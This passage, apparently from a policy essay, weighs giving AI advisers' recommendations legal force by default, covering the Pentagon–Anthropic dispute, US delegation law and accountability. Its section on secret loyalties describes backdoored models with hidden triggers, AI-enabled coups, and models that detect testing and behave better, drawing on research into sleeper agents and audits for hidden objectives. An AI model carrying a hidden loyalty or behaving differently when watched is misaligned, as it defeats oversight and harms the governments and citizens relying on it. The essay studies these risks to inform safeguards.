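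AI developers could gain power without deliberately slanting the advice. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that language models carry values from their training and from companies' design choices. People who take the output for neutral information may adopt those values without realizing it, so a few developers could nudge a whole population in the same direction. They also warn of a monoculture of advice, in which people who consult similar models may all make the same mistakes. The result can be worse for society even when the model improves each person's decisions taken alone.

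This matters for overrides because a leader who rejects AI advice for a good reason needs an audience like Lohmann's specialists to recognize it. If journalists, opposition politicians and university economists consult the same model, they may find its advice convincing for the same hidden reason, and a leader who rightly refused it will look reckless. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies so far measure people's willingness to use AI or their self-reported use. Few observe people relying on it for important decisions, so the extent of the problem is unknown. Different prompts, competing models and ordinary distrust of machines could reduce the problem.

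### The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and Anthropic

The US government has already treated a developer's control over its model as a threat. In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in a $200 million AI contract. According to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, the company later declined to remove two restrictions on military use of Claude, one on lethal autonomous warfare and the other on surveillance of American citizens. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and on March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude its products.

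Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to the appeals court's opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). If a human adviser objects to a policy and resigns, the government can hire somebody else, but a developer's objection applies to every copy of its model.

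On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation.

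In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different conclusion about a parallel designation under another law. It ruled that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and could point to no credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The president had also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and the government had banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind these measures "slim".

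The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words suggest that Congress had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

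Katsas's concern would remain even if Anthropic won. The majority relied on what the company might do to Claude, and any developer could do the same to its own model. If the Pentagon can reasonably worry about a model it uses under a contract it can end, a legislature has more reason to worry about one whose advice becomes law after ten days. But the Pentagon's response shows what a government can do to a developer whose terms it dislikes. A statute limits the dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor, while a company that supplied an official adviser would have only its contract and the courts to protect it, and it might change the model's advice to keep the government's business.

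The Commerce Department exercised control more directly on June 12, 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government now licenses such models in practice. If another country had given one of those models an official role, an American agency could have left that country without the model's advice for 19 days, nearly twice as long as the legislature had to object in the epidemic example.

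### Secret loyalties and seizures of power

The most extreme worry is that somebody could use an AI adviser to take over a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. The attempt fails if enough soldiers refuse to follow orders or enough officials stop working. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that check.

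The 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. A small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. Or somebody at a developer could secretly train a model to serve them while it behaved normally in tests. If AI systems then helped to build their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without anyone inserting it again.

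Researchers have shown that part of this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. When the researchers searched for prompts that set off bad behavior and penalized it, the models learned to hide the behavior better. The experiment shows that a model can pass many tests while keeping a hidden trigger, but not that any developer has put one in a product, because the researchers planted the behavior themselves.

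Default force would make a secretly loyal AI adviser more dangerous, because it would no longer have to persuade anyone to act. It might recommend, with plausible reasons each time, buying more systems from the same developer, then adopting a new procedure for approving security clearances, then granting emergency powers during a crisis in which the legislature can't easily meet.

AI advice alone probably could not complete a coup, because human officials would still have to carry out the advice. The prime minister's staff might ask why the adviser keeps recommending the same company, and an army officer might refuse an order that plainly broke the constitution. The risk grows if AI systems also carry out the government's decisions, particularly if they come from the same developer as the adviser. A legislature takes a much smaller risk if it gives force to AI advice on hospital staffing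 than if it includes policing or elections.

### American limits on delegation to private bodies

The US Constitution offers some protection against giving a company the power to govern. In 1935 Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half of the miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind every other producer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated.

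An AI developer could have a similar conflict if its model advised on electricity prices, copyright, taxes on data centers or AI regulation. The same objection would apply to a statute that required the government to follow a company's model on such questions, with no official able to refuse.

Default force would be easier to defend, as *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service for poor and rural households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private nonprofit company projects how much the program will need each quarter, and the FCC uses those projections to set the rate the telecommunications companies pay. Under the FCC's rules, the projections count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days, so a private body's projections already have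 default force in American law.

The Supreme Court upheld the program by six votes to three. It reasoned that the private company only advises, because the FCC can revise the projections and makes the final decision. Similarly, in *Braidwood*, the health secretary's unused power of review was enough. In both cases the Court gave much more weight to who held final authority than to how often they used it.

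The same reasoning would probably protect a law that made AI advice take effect after ten days, as long as an accountable agency could revise or reject the advice. The comparison is imperfect, because the FCC tells its contractor in detail how to make the projections, while advice to close schools involves much more judgment. Still, the doctrine is better at stopping a law from explicitly giving power to a company than at stopping an agency from approving whatever the company's model recommends.

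Courts might also disagree about who had received the power. A company could say that it had only sold the government a tool. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that the legal standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review assume human officials. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that these systems now hold power of their own and need checks like those on other powerful institutions, but they don't claim that the systems are persons. The proposal draws attention to this problem, but a court that focused on the system as an actor could overlook the company that can quickly retrain it.

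### Decisions that need an answerable person

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) object to delegating certain decisions, which they call the "non-delegable core", even to a system that nobody has tampered with. They argue that governing includes being accountable for what one decides, so a person must answer for any decision that exercises governing authority, however good the system's output is.

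A government may have to choose which of two towns to protect from a flood. If a minister decides, the people whose homes flood can demand an explanation and vote against that minister. If the law gave the decision to an AI system outright, they could question the developer about the system's training or the legislature about the law, but they could not question anyone who had made the decision and was answerable for it. On this view, that would be a problem even if the system might choose better than the minister, because residents are owed an answer as well as a good decision.

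A serious reply is that people value accountability largely because it leads to better decisions, and a flood victim might prefer a system that saves more homes to a minister who can be held accountable. Engin and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. They describe ability without legitimacy as "authoritarian efficiency" and propose combining machine capability with human authority.

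The argument is strong against full delegation. When advice takes effect by default, the legislature remains formally answerable because it could have stopped the advice, but that means little if legislators seldom object, as the epidemic example suggested. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that supervision can become automatic approval when the machine supplies both the options and the default. The argument also does not settle how much of government belongs in the core. Tucker's test for central banks is whether officials would make major choices about values or who gets what. By that test, choosing between the towns would belong in the core, but predicting the height of the river would not.

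### Replies from the other side

Central bankers, judges and members of expert panels are also unelected, and interest groups capture them too, as defenders of AI advisers can point out. But the law usually divides the power to choose these people and makes its use visible. For example, the Senate votes publicly on the Fed's governors. The comparison would support AI advisers more convincingly if model developers faced similar checks before changing a model with an official role.

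Defenders have a better argument about testing, because auditors can run a model on thousands of cases under controlled conditions, which they cannot do with a human expert. In the supplier example, they could give a copy of the model 10,000 pairs of equally good bids with the companies' names swapped at random. A fair model would choose the developer's partner about 5,000 times, while the tilted model would choose it about 5,200 times. With a fair model, a gap that large in the partner's favor would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 such tests, so auditors could easily detect a tilt that the real contracts could not reveal.

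But auditors would have to know what to look for. A test for favoritism toward one supplier would miss a bias on fishing quotas, and a model with a hidden trigger would pass unless the auditors happened to set it off. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better.

The other reply is that leaders who ignore advice are dangerous too, would-be autocrats perhaps most of all. An adviser whose recommendations took effect by default could slow such a leader down, for example by blocking cuts to the election authority's budget. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, so they don't regard powerful AI only as a threat. But a leader who controlled the adviser could also use the legal force of its recommendations, so any leader who didn't control it would have a strong reason to take control of its developer.

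The benefit of restraining leaders also depends on a small margin. In the earlier example, the law did more good than harm because the adviser was right in 18 of the 30 disputes decided in its favor. Somebody who corrupted four of those 18 answers would leave the adviser right in 14 and wrong in 16. This would barely change the system's overall accuracy, because the leader and the adviser agree on most questions.

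### Remedies and their weaknesses

Governments could consult several models from different developers. If three models each had an independent 20 percent chance of capture, the chance that a majority were captured would be about 10 percent. If advice took effect only when all three agreed, all three would have to be captured for bad advice to be forced into effect, and the chance of that is below 1 percent. But there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one was captured and could be used to block good advice. Real models are also less independent than this assumes, because developers use much of the same training data and similar methods, and one government may have authority over all the developers.

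A publicly controlled model would shift influence over the adviser from a private developer to the state, and often to the leaders the advice is supposed to restrain. Kazakhstan's SKAI already runs on state infrastructure. A legislature could put a public model under an independent board, but the executive might try to appoint the board's members, as it has with vaccine advisers. A public body might also lack the money and staff to keep up with the leading companies.

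Outside auditors could examine a model before it received any legal role. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An audit may therefore depend on access that only the developer can give. The audit also goes out of date when the model is updated. A law could give force only to the version that the auditors had examined, but the government would then have to keep using that version, including its flaws, until a new audit was complete.

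Lawmakers could make the adviser's legal role expire after, say, two years unless they voted to renew it. The developer would then have to show results to keep the role. But it would also have a reason to lobby, and by the time of the vote the government might have lost the staff who used to do the work. Congress made most of its expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent partly because so many people had come to rely on them. A developer whose model ran half of a country's permit system would be in a stronger position to press for renewal than most taxpayers were.

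Finally, the law could make overrides easier, for example by letting a legislative committee suspend any AI recommendation for a month. If the burden of an override in the earlier example fell from 3 to 1, the leader would reject advice with a tilt of 2, and whoever steered the system could tilt each decision less than half as much without being overridden. But this would make it just as easy for a leader facing an election to reject sound advice. A committee could at least require a public statement of reasons for each suspension, which is easy to provide when the reasons are good. That would work best if the people judging those reasons could check them without asking the same model.
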